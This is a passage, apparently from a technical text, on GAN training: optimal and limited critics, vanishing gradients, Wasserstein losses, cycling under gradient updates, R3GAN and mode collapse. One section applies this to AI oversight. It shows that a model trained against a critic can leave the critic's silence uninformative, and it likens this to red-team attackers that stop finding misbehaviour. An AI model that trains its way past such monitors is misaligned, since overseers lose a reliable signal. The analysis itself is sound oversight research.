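The theorem assumes that every possible image has some chance of appearing in the data. Without this assumption, the critic's energy for images that never appear is not fixed. The original GAN has a similar gap, because the formula for $D^*$ is undefined for images that appear in neither the dataset nor the generator's output. A critic might keep giving such images bad scores, but once they stop appearing in training, its payoff no longer depends on those scores. Zhao and colleagues, who wanted to keep using their critic as a digit classifier, considered the flat energies undesirable and shrank the margin to zero during training to avoid them.

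Other payoffs make the generator minimize other measures of difference. *The Minimax Principle II* starts with a critic that answers only "real" or "generated" and scores it by how much more often it answers "real" for the data than for the generator's output. In the example, the best such critic answers "real" only for cats, which make up 50% of the data and 20% of the generator's output. The gap of 30 percentage points is the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is also zero when the generator matches the data, and then no such critic can do better than guessing.

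### If the generator cannot match the data

The derivation assumed that both players had unlimited capacity, so the critic could pick any output for any image and the generator could produce any distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if the critic reaches its optimum at every step. But their proof assumes that training updates the generator's distribution directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that real training updates network parameters instead, so the result does not apply.

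Biau and colleagues call an exact match "a very special case, which is of no interest", because real data are too complex for any generator in the family to reproduce. Some divergence then remains between the best available generator and the data, so the best critic against that generator is not constant.

That critic's usefulness depends on what the generator cannot do. Suppose the generator in the example must make at least 30% of its images horses. The generator with the smallest divergence then produces 43.75% cats, 26.25% dogs and 30% horses, and the best critic outputs 0.533 for cats and dogs but 0.4 for horses. An overseer could use the critic to find the kinds of images that the generator makes too often.

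Now suppose the generator cannot draw horses at all. It does best with 62.5% cats and 37.5% dogs. The best critic then outputs 1 for a horse, because only the dataset contains any, and 0.444 for both cats and dogs. The critic still partly distinguishes the dataset from the generator, but it gives the same score to everything the generator makes. Because the generator can freely exchange cats for dogs, it has evened out their scores, which now reflect only the fault it cannot avoid, the missing horses.

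In practice, the critic can usually still tell the two sources apart to some extent when training ends, according to *The Minimax Principle II*. This doesn't necessarily mean the generator is flawed. The chapter notes that a large enough network can distinguish two finite samples from the same distribution simply because they contain different items. For example, a critic may give a training image a high score because it recognizes that image.

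### If the critic is limited

A critic can also output ½ everywhere while the distributions still differ. For example, the original generator produces 20% cats, 30% dogs and 50% horses, and a critic might be unable to distinguish cats from horses. In both the data and the generator's output, 70% of the images are cats or horses and 30% are dogs, so this critic's best output is ½ for every image, just as it would be if the generator matched the data.

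Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that every critic of limited size has blind spots of this kind. They considered a generator that stores $m$ images drawn at random from the true distribution and outputs one of them each time. If the critic has $p$ parameters and $m$ is somewhat larger than $p/\varepsilon^2$, then with high probability the critic's advantage over always answering ½ is at most $\varepsilon$.

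A network with $p$ parameters can compute only a limited number of substantially different functions. For any one function, the average over a large random sample is close to the average over the whole distribution. With enough images in the sample, this holds for all the functions at once, so no setting of the parameters lets the network reliably distinguish the sample from the full distribution.

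A finite list of samples can be very different from the distribution it came from. Arora and colleagues show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a Gaussian distribution and any finite sample from it is $\log 2$, the largest value possible. A critic with unlimited capacity would get the maximum payoff, while one with $p$ parameters can hardly do better than guessing. More training data does not help the smaller critic, because its capacity limits it.

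They also proved that this outcome can be stable. If the generators can come close to producing any single image, then a mixture of a moderate number of them, together with a critic that always outputs ½, is an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than a small amount by switching. The theorem assumes bounded payoffs, which rules out the plain logarithm, but developers often use a capped version anyway.

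Despite this result, a GAN with a constant critic may still have learned the data distribution. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reports that later work found generators for which a limited critic is good enough. If such a generator can produce the data distribution exactly, a small difference measured by the critic implies a small difference between the generated and data distributions. A developer would have to show that this condition holds for their system.

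Making the critic as large as possible also causes a problem, because the dataset is finite. A critic with unlimited capacity could separate the training images from those of a perfect generator, which would draw new images from the same distribution. The generator would have to copy the training images to leave this critic without an advantage. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise warn that fully optimizing the critic on a finite dataset would cause overfitting.

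Therefore, if a critic finds nothing, there may be no fault, or there may be one that this critic can't detect. The same is true of an attacker that stops finding ways to make a language model misbehave.

### What silence is worth to an overseer

The cost of this ambiguity depends on how an overseer uses the critic. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are flawed, and that a critic either flags an output or stays silent. It stays silent on 95% of sound outputs and 20% of flawed ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an output is flawed, given that the critic was silent, is

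$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 0.023.$$

The critic's silence has cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 2.3%. Now suppose that the model trains against this critic until the critic is silent on 95% of flawed outputs, the same rate as for sound ones. The two 0.95s cancel, and the chance of a flaw after silence is 10%, the same as without any critic. How much silence changes that chance depends on the ratio between the two rates of silence. When the ratio equals 1, the overseer learns nothing from the critic, and the equilibrium is uninformative.

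Training may also have removed flaws, which the table includes as a third case.

| Situation | Flawed outputs | Silent on sound outputs | Silent on flawed outputs | Outputs flagged | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 95% | 20% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| After training, flaws as common as before | 10% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 10% |
| After training, flaws rare | 1% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 1% |

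In the third case the critic is as uninformative as in the second, but the overseer is better off than before training because the outputs have improved. The critic flags 5% of outputs in both cases, so an overseer who watches only the critic cannot tell whether one output in ten is flawed or one in a hundred. To find out, the overseer needs a separate estimate of the flaw rate, for instance from people who check a random sample by hand.

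Training could also fix every flaw the critic catches and no others. Before training, the critic missed 20% of the flawed outputs, or 2% of all outputs. These would remain, so the overseer would accept flawed outputs at about the same rate as before. The benefit would be fewer discarded outputs, since the critic would flag about 5% of outputs instead of 12.5%.

In a GAN, a fault is a departure from the training data. If 10% of the training images have a defect that the overseer cares about, a generator that matches the data perfectly reproduces the defect in 10% of its images. The best critic then outputs ½ for every image, defective or not, even though neither player is limited in any way.

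### A perfect critic before equilibrium

At equilibrium, the critic outputs ½ for everything because it can find no difference between real and generated images. People often confuse this with another problem in GAN training, in which the generator stops learning because the critic is too good. That critic separates real and generated images without error but gives the generator no gradient to follow.

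The generator learns from how the critic's output changes when its image changes slightly. If the critic outputs 0 for a generated image and every similar image, small changes don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed why we should expect such critics. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, while a generator may take only a hundred random numbers as input. Its outputs then lie on a thin surface with at most a hundred dimensions inside a 12,288-dimensional space. Strong evidence indicates that real images are concentrated on a thin surface too.

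Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a large region, just as two curves on paper typically cross at isolated points. Almost every image therefore belongs to only one source. The formula $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{gen}})$ gives 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones, and a critic can output these values and still be flat around almost every image. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are.

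To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new critic from scratch. The critic reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generated images were very good. In the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps of critic training.

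The generator minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence only if the critic is close to optimal, but the gradient disappears as the critic approaches the optimum. The experiment also suggests caution about using perfect critics to judge quality, because a network can completely separate two sources by differences that a person looking at the images would not notice or care about.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen weak gradients early in training, when the critic easily rejects the generator's images. To strengthen them, they had the generator maximize $\log D(x)$ instead of minimizing $\log(1 - D(x))$. A critic usually computes its probability by mapping an unrestricted number $s$ to the range from 0 to 1. When $D$ is 0.01, the slope with respect to $s$ has size 0.01 for the original loss and 0.99 for the replacement. The game is no longer zero-sum after this change, but Goodfellow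 and colleagues say it has the same fixed point.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when the critic is optimal and the distributions overlap, the gradient of the replacement loss is that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}$. Because of the minus sign, the JSD term pushes the two distributions apart. The KL term heavily penalizes images that look fake but barely penalizes missing kinds of image. When they repeated the experiment with this loss, the gradients grew quickly and became noisier as the critic improved, and the updates made the images worse.

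### The Wasserstein remedy

Developers can restore the gradient by adding random noise to both the real and the generated images. The noise spreads each surface out until the two overlap, and developers can reduce the noise as training goes on. This works in theory, but the measured difference depends on the amount of noise.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the generated distribution is from the real one. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. In the paper's example, the real data is spread evenly along a vertical line at position 0, and the generator produces the same line at position $\theta$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log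 2$ for every $\theta$ except 0, where it is 0, so it gives no indication of which way to move the generated line. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other.

Trying every way of moving the earth would be far too slow, but the distance also equals the result of a game against a restricted critic:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)].$$

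The critic $f$ can output any number, not just a probability, but its outputs for two inputs may not differ by more than the distance between those inputs. In the example with a positive $\theta$, the best critic scores each point by how far left it is. The real line gets 0 and the generated line gets $-\theta$, so the difference is $\theta$. The generator can raise its score by moving its line left, and the score has the same slope whether the lines are far apart or nearly touching. Without the limit on how much its outputs can differ, the critic could make the difference between the two lines' scores arbitrarily large.

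*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that this critic's gradient with respect to its input is better behaved than an ordinary GAN critic's. A developer can therefore train the critic as close to the optimum as time allows, which Arjovsky and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, the critic took five steps for each generator step.

The restriction is hard to enforce on a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. A wide clipping range makes the critic slow to train, while a narrow one can bring back vanishing gradients in deep networks. A later alternative adds a penalty when the critic's slope differs from 1. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, argue for penalizing only slopes above 1, since the theory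 does not require the slope to be exactly 1 everywhere.

The Wasserstein loss changes the gradients on the way to the equilibrium, but it does not make the critic informative once the generator reaches it. When the distributions match, every critic gets a payoff of zero, and the generator can improve its payoff by changing its output unless the critic gives all the images in the data the same score. The critic in a real Wasserstein GAN is also a network of limited size, so it still measures only the differences that such a network can compute. The theorems of Arora and colleagues cover this loss too.

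## Choosing the updates: why training cycles instead of settling

The Wasserstein loss gives the generator a usable gradient, but this is not enough to bring two models to an equilibrium. When a single model trains on a fixed score, each small enough step along the gradient raises the score, so the model cannot return to earlier parameters. Two models training against each other keep changing each other's score, so both can improve against their current opponent and still return to earlier parameters.

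### Four ways to play xy

In the simplest example, one player picks a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and another picks $y$ to make it large. This is matching pennies with a change of variables. Even's expected payoff there was $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which becomes $xy$ when $x = 2q-1$ and $y = 2p-1$. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, which corresponds to both players flipping fair coins. To keep the algebra short, $x$ and $y$ can be any numbers here, not just those between −1 and 1.

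The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the direction of $x$ and $x$ in the direction of $y$. If both players move at once with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t.$$

The step $(-\eta y, \eta x)$ is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so by Pythagoras it multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or about 145 over 1,000 steps.

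Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. At $\eta = 0.1$, one lap takes 63 steps and adds 37% to the distance; at $\eta = 0.01$, it takes 628 steps and adds 3%. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, note that the drift away from equilibrium persists even if the players shrink their steps over time. They studied what happens when the players take turns, so that $y$ responds to the new $x$:

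$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}.$$

Substituting these formulas shows that $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ never changes, so the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from it stays within about 5% of its starting value.

To get closer, the players can look ahead. In the extragradient method, each first computes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using the slopes at the trial point:

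$$\tilde x = x_t - \eta y_t, \quad \tilde y = y_t + \eta x_t; \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \tilde y, \quad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \tilde x.$$

The trial point is slightly further round the circle, so using the slopes there makes the real step point slightly inwards. Each real step multiplies the distance from the centre by $\sqrt{1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4}$, which is less than 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

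Extragradient needs two gradient calculations per step. The optimistic method gets a similar effect from one, by assuming that the gradient will change as much as it did last time:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

For a step size of 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the four methods compare as follows.

| Update | Distance multiplied per step by | Distance after 1,000 steps |
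|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.005 | 145 |
| Alternating | 1 on average | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 0.995 | 0.007 |
| Optimistic | 0.995 | 0.006 |

### Average play and current play

When players circle the equilibrium, the average of their positions is close to it. After 1,000 alternating steps, the distance from that average to the equilibrium is at most about 2% of the starting distance. Averages end up near the equilibrium much more generally, which can be proved with a short argument about regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned per round by playing the best single fixed strategy against the opponent's actual moves.

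Suppose both players have a regret of at most $\varepsilon$, and the maximizing player earned $\bar v$ per round. No fixed strategy would have earned that player more than $\bar v + \varepsilon$ per round. In a game like matching pennies, the payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so a fixed strategy earns the same per round against the opponent's sequence of strategies as it would against their average strategy. The maximizing player therefore can't earn more than $\bar v + \varepsilon$ against the opponent's average strategy. By the same reasoning, the minimizing player can't keep the payoff below $\bar v - \varepsilon$ against the maximizing player's average strategy. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching.

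Players can achieve low regret without their strategies ever settling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies players who favour whatever would have worked best so far, subject to a penalty on extreme strategies. In continuous time, where steps are infinitely small, these players' regret shrinks quickly, in proportion to $1/t$. But if the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every run of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Play is sure to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is in pure strategies.

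Averaging the players' positions also doesn't help if they spiral outwards. After 1,000 simultaneous steps in the $xy$ game, the average position is 1.4 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point.

To use the average, a developer has to average strategies, and a generator's strategy is the distribution of its outputs. Suppose half of the real data are −1 and half are +1, and a generator with one parameter $\theta$ always outputs $\theta$. If training switches between $\theta = -1$ and $\theta = 1$, an equal mixture of the two generators matches the data exactly. But a generator with the average parameter, 0, outputs only 0, which never occurs in the data. The regret argument fails for averaged parameters because the payoff is not linear in them.

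*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) averages outputs instead. It stores earlier versions of both networks and trains each new generator against the past critics, and each new critic against the past generators. In one example, the data are zeros and ones, with 25% ones. When each player makes its best response to the latest opponent, the generator flips between all zeros and all ones forever. When each player responds to the opponent's history, the generator still flips, but the average over its own history converges to the data. Ge and colleagues prove this for GANs with large enough networks, and prove that a single critic converges to the optimal one. The developer must keep a collection of generators, because the latest one alone may be badly wrong.

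### From two numbers to a GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, a minimal GAN that still cycles. The real data are always 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the critic gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, with a high score marking the point as generated. With the Wasserstein loss, the payoff is $\theta\psi$, the same as in the $xy$ game. With the original logarithmic loss, the payoff is close to $\theta\psi/2$ near the equilibrium, so training behaves like the $xy$ game with half the step size.

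If $\theta$ is positive, the critic's slope grows and pushes the generator down towards 0. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope begins to fall only after $\theta$ becomes negative, and the same process then happens in reverse. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps always increase the distance from the equilibrium, and in their experiments alternating steps circled it.

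A critic that is flat at the equilibrium would leave the generator where it is. They therefore subtract a penalty from the critic's payoff for having a slope on real images ($R_1$) or on generated ones ($R_2$):

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2.$$

In the Dirac-GAN, both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$. In the notation of the $xy$ game, the critic's update becomes $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta(x_t - \gamma y_t)$. With $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, 100 simultaneous updates reduce the distance to the equilibrium to about 1% of its starting value. The penalty is zero when the critic is flat, so it does not move the equilibrium. By contrast, the usual penalty for Wasserstein GANs pushes the critic's slope toward 1, so the critic keeps pushing a generator that has already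 matched the data.

A year before these results, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) that the original GAN, with no penalty, converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The Dirac-GAN doesn't contradict this theorem because it violates one of the conditions, that generators near the equilibrium produce the same range of images as the dataset. Its critic can tilt freely because the line pivots on the only real data point, where the score is 0 whatever the slope. If the data were spread between −1 and 1, a tilted critic would give high or low scores to points that are equally common in both sources. Such scores worsen the critic's logarithmic loss, which pulls the critic back to flat. They don't worsen the Wasserstein loss, which is linear, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that it can cycle even with spread-out data.

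Mescheder and colleagues consider the Dirac-GAN the more realistic case. Real images probably lie on a thin surface, as Arjovsky and Bottou argued, so a critic's scores can rise or fall in any direction leading off that surface while its scores for real images stay the same. The theory gives these results on convergence near an equilibrium.

| Method | Data spread through the whole space | Data on a thin surface |
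|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | Converges | Not always |
| Wasserstein GAN, weights clipped or slope held near 1 | Not always | Not always |
| Noise added to all images | Converges | Converges |
| Penalty $R_1$ or $R_2$ | Converges | Converges |

The negative results for Wasserstein GANs assume a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that the version with slopes near 1 has produced good images anyway, so training can be useful even when it does not converge. The positive results assume small learning rates, a generator that can match the data and a critic that can detect any small departure from it. They also don't cover training that starts far from the equilibrium, as all training from scratch does.

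### When there is no equilibrium, or no fast way to find one

If the generator cannot match the data, training may have no equilibrium to converge to. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that several GAN games can lack even a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small change.

*On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) gives a simple example. The critic picks one direction in the data space and compares the average squared size of the real and generated samples along it. Its payoff is the square of the difference between the two averages. The generator can always reduce this payoff to zero in any single direction, but with finitely many samples and a restricted generator, it almost surely cannot do so in every direction at once. The critic then switches to a direction where a difference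 remains, the generator adjusts, and no pair of strategies is stable. Zhang also shows that the same problem has a unique equilibrium when the critic has the right symmetry, so changing the critic can sometimes restore an equilibrium.

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose a weaker target, the proximal equilibrium, in which the generator moves first and the critic then replies with the best strategy in a limited neighbourhood. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that the size of this neighbourhood determines how far the target is from a Nash equilibrium. If the critic can't move, the target is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If it can move anywhere, the generator minimizes the best critic's payoff, and a solution exists under mild conditions. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that the best generator for a Wasserstein GAN is always part of a proximal equilibrium. This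 suits the purpose of a GAN, since the developer usually keeps the generator and discards the critic.

Even when a solution exists, it may be hard to compute. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, studied smooth payoffs without the curvature that the minimax theorem needs, for players whose choices obey linear constraints. They proved three things:

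- Deciding whether a min-max point exists is NP-hard, even if an approximate one would do.
- An approximate local min-max point always exists if the approximation is loose enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method.
- An algorithm that can only ask for the payoff and its gradient at chosen points may need exponentially many queries. Finding an approximate local minimum for a single model takes far fewer.

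The 2020 proof relied on constraints that make one player's allowed choices depend on what the other chooses. The two networks in a GAN have no such constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the argument and showed that when each player has different constraints, the problem is hard even for payoffs built from products like $xy$. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) then showed that finding a local min-max point remains PPAD-hard when every parameter has its own fixed range, which is close to how developers cap the weights of a network.

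These worst-case results make it unlikely that anyone will find an update rule that quickly solves every such game, but they do not show that a typical GAN is one of the hard cases.

### What speaks for each remedy

Gradient penalties have the best support because they have a convergence theorem and results on real images. Mescheder and colleagues used $R_1$ to train a generator for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and another for faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Without a penalty, training on these problems quickly collapsed, and the generator produced only a few kinds of image. The drawbacks are that the developer has to choose $\gamma$ and that differentiating through a gradient makes each step slower.

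Using different learning rates for the two players has weaker support. In the $xy$ game with simultaneous steps, step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$ multiply the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + \eta_x\eta_y}$ at each step, if each coordinate is measured in suitable units. Only the product matters, so speeding up one player and slowing down the other by the same factor changes nothing. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that a faster critic did not help the Dirac-GAN. The convergence proof for using different learning rates assumes that the best critic changes smoothly with the generator, which is not true in the Dirac-GAN.

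*Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model in which the ratio of the rates does matter. When a generated point carries more probability than the real point it sits at, the ratio helps determine whether it stays there. Becker and colleagues also found stable equilibria in which too many generated points crowd around one real point, so training may settle without matching the real data.

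Extragradient and optimistic steps don't change the payoffs, so a developer can use them even when no one has worked out a suitable penalty. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis prove in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that with a fixed step size, the current strategies, not just their average, approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ optimistic steps. The proof covers smooth monotone games, which include $xy$ and other games with the right curvature, but generally not games between neural networks.

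Weight averaging only requires the program to keep one extra copy of the network. It works when the weights circle a good solution, as in the Dirac-GAN, where the average of $\theta$ over a lap is close to 0, the correct answer. It fails when the weights move between different solutions, as in the example with −1 and +1. Averaging doesn't affect training if the developer only saves the averaged copy for later, but in AdvGame the averaged copies also generate the training examples.

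### R3GAN: a test of the penalties

If instability came mainly from the loss, then a GAN with a better loss should train without the many tricks that developers have added over the years. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, tested this with a system called R3GAN. It combines both penalties with a loss that compares images in pairs, an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) by Jolicoeur-Martineau. With $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$, the critic maximizes and the generator minimizes

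$$\mathbb{E}\,[f(D(G(z)) - D(x))],$$

where $G(z)$ is a generated image and $x$ a real one. The critic's scores matter only relative to each other, which makes it harder for the generator to do well by pushing all its images just past a single boundary. Huang and colleagues prove that this loss does not always converge by itself, but does converge near an equilibrium with either $R_1$ or $R_2$.

They first tried it on StackedMNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. The divergence column measures how unevenly the generator produces these combinations, and 0 is best.

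| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |
| Original | $R_1$ only | Training failed | – |

The failures with $R_1$ alone show that a local guarantee can do little to stabilize training in practice. Huang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 for the paired loss, and none made training stable. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to limit the critic's slope on generated ones. The slope on generated images exploded whenever training failed. With both penalties, either loss was stable, and the paired loss produced more varied images.

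Next, they removed the special features of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, and rebuilt it with newer components. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of real and generated images as computed by an image classifier; lower is better. On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52 after a short training run. Removing its special features worsened the score to 12.46, the new loss improved it only to 11.65, and newer network designs improved it to 7.05. Most of the improvement therefore came from the networks, although Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss let them change the networks freely. They also had to avoid momentum, a common way to speed up gradient steps, and layers that normalize the network's internal values, because both often make GAN training fail.

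After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on these faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It also did better than every diffusion model in the comparison. R3GAN runs its network once to make an image, while each diffusion model must run its network the number of times shown in the last column.

| Dataset and image width | R3GAN | Best diffusion model compared | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
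| Faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
| Faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.39 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 1.27 | 2.87 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

Some earlier GANs had even lower (better) FIDs, but their critics contained a classifier trained on ImageNet. The FID also uses such a classifier, so putting one in the critic can improve the score without making the images look better to people. R3GAN's images were about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less.

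This is good evidence that a well-chosen loss removes the old instability in small image generators, but weaker evidence about large ones. Huang and colleagues did not test ImageNet above 64 pixels or text-to-image generation, and some of the diffusion models they compared, such as EDM from 2022, were several years old.

### The place of GANs today

By 2025, diffusion models had replaced GANs as the standard choice for large image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. It trains on a fixed objective without an opponent, so it avoids the cycling described here, but making each image takes many runs of the network.

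Adversarial losses are still used largely to reduce the number of steps that diffusion models need to generate an image. In distillation, a developer trains a second network to produce in one to four steps what the diffusion model produces in dozens, and some methods add a critic that compares the second network's images with real ones. The second network usually starts from the diffusion model's weights, so its images are already fairly close to the data when adversarial training begins. This starting point suits the local convergence theorems much better than random weights do, but it does not guarantee that the theorems' other conditions hold.

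Researchers also still use standalone GANs where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate time-lapse images of embryos and cites the model's stability as one reason for choosing it.

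## Keeping outputs varied: mode collapse in generators and attackers

In the $xy$ game, cycling means that two numbers circle a point. In a GAN whose data contain many kinds of image, cycling often appears as mode collapse, in which the generator comes to produce only a few kinds although many would be right. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse to a single image is rare, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images with the same colours and textures, or many views of the same dog. Attackers trained against language models have a similar problem.

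### Why the generator abandons most of the data

The generator's outputs affect only one part of the GAN payoff, which the generator tries to lower:

$$\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,\log(1 - D(x)).$$

This is an average of separate scores, one for each output, with no term for the kinds of image the generator never makes. Against a fixed critic, the generator therefore does best by producing only the kind with the highest $D$.

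Suppose the real data fall into four equally common clusters, A to D, and the generator and critic take turns making their best response to each other. Each row shows the generator's output and the critic's best response to it.

| Generator's output | Critic on A | Critic on B | Critic on C | Critic on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% A, 30% B, 20% C, 10% D | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| All D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
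| All A | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The generator initially produces too little of D, so the critic gives D the highest score and the generator switches to producing only D. The critic then lowers D's score, and the generator switches to one of the other three clusters, in this case A. By the last row, D's score is 1 again, so the generator can return to D.

The outcome depends on which model commits first. If the generator does (min-max), producing only one cluster gives a payoff of −0.626 after the critic's best reply, while an even spread gives −1.386. The generator minimises the payoff, so it covers all four clusters. If the critic commits first (max-min), its best choice is to output ½ for every cluster, which also gives −1.386. Every mixture of the clusters, including a single cluster, is then an equally good reply for the generator. The game's value is the same in both orders, but only min-max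 rewards the generator for matching the data. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that simultaneous gradient steps do not clearly favour either order and often behave like max-min.

Mao, Tan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* that when each turn is fully optimized, the generator jumps from one limited range of outputs to another unless the ratio of generated to real images is the same everywhere in the data. Updates in practice are much smaller but go in the same direction. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) describe each ordinary generator step in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* as a partial collapse towards the point the critic scores highest. When they trained a standard GAN on eight clusters arranged in a circle, the generator put most of its output in one cluster at a time and kept moving around the circle without settling.

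Replacing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of difference between distributions that people often blame for mode collapse, does not solve the problem. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that GANs built on other divergences collapse too, often to fewer kinds of image than the Jensen-Shannon divergence would favour.

Collapse can also be stable. Becker and colleagues describe equilibria in which too many generated points crowd around one real point. How closely they crowd depends on the critic's width, which is how far a change in its score at one point spreads to neighbouring points. A wider critic makes this kind of collapse less likely, but it also distinguishes nearby points less well, which slows convergence once the generator is close to the data.

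### Detecting what is missing

Looking at a page of samples is a poor test for mode collapse. Metz and colleagues trained four versions of a GAN on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and saw no obvious difference in sample quality but measured differences in variety. Collapse can even make samples look better, because the generator can concentrate on the most typical images.

If the kinds of output are known in advance, a developer can count them. For clusters of points, *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that a cluster is lost if no generated point lies within three standard deviations of its centre. For StackedMNIST, which has 1,000 combinations of three digits, a trained classifier identifies the digits in each image. Metz and colleagues generated 25,600 images and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

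Lin and colleagues note that such counts ignore imbalance. A generator that produced one combination 80% of the time and spread the rest evenly would still cover about 994 of the 1,000 combinations in a sample of this size. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true shares would reveal the imbalance. It would be about 5.0, compared with 0 for a perfect match and 6.9 for a generator that produced only one combination.

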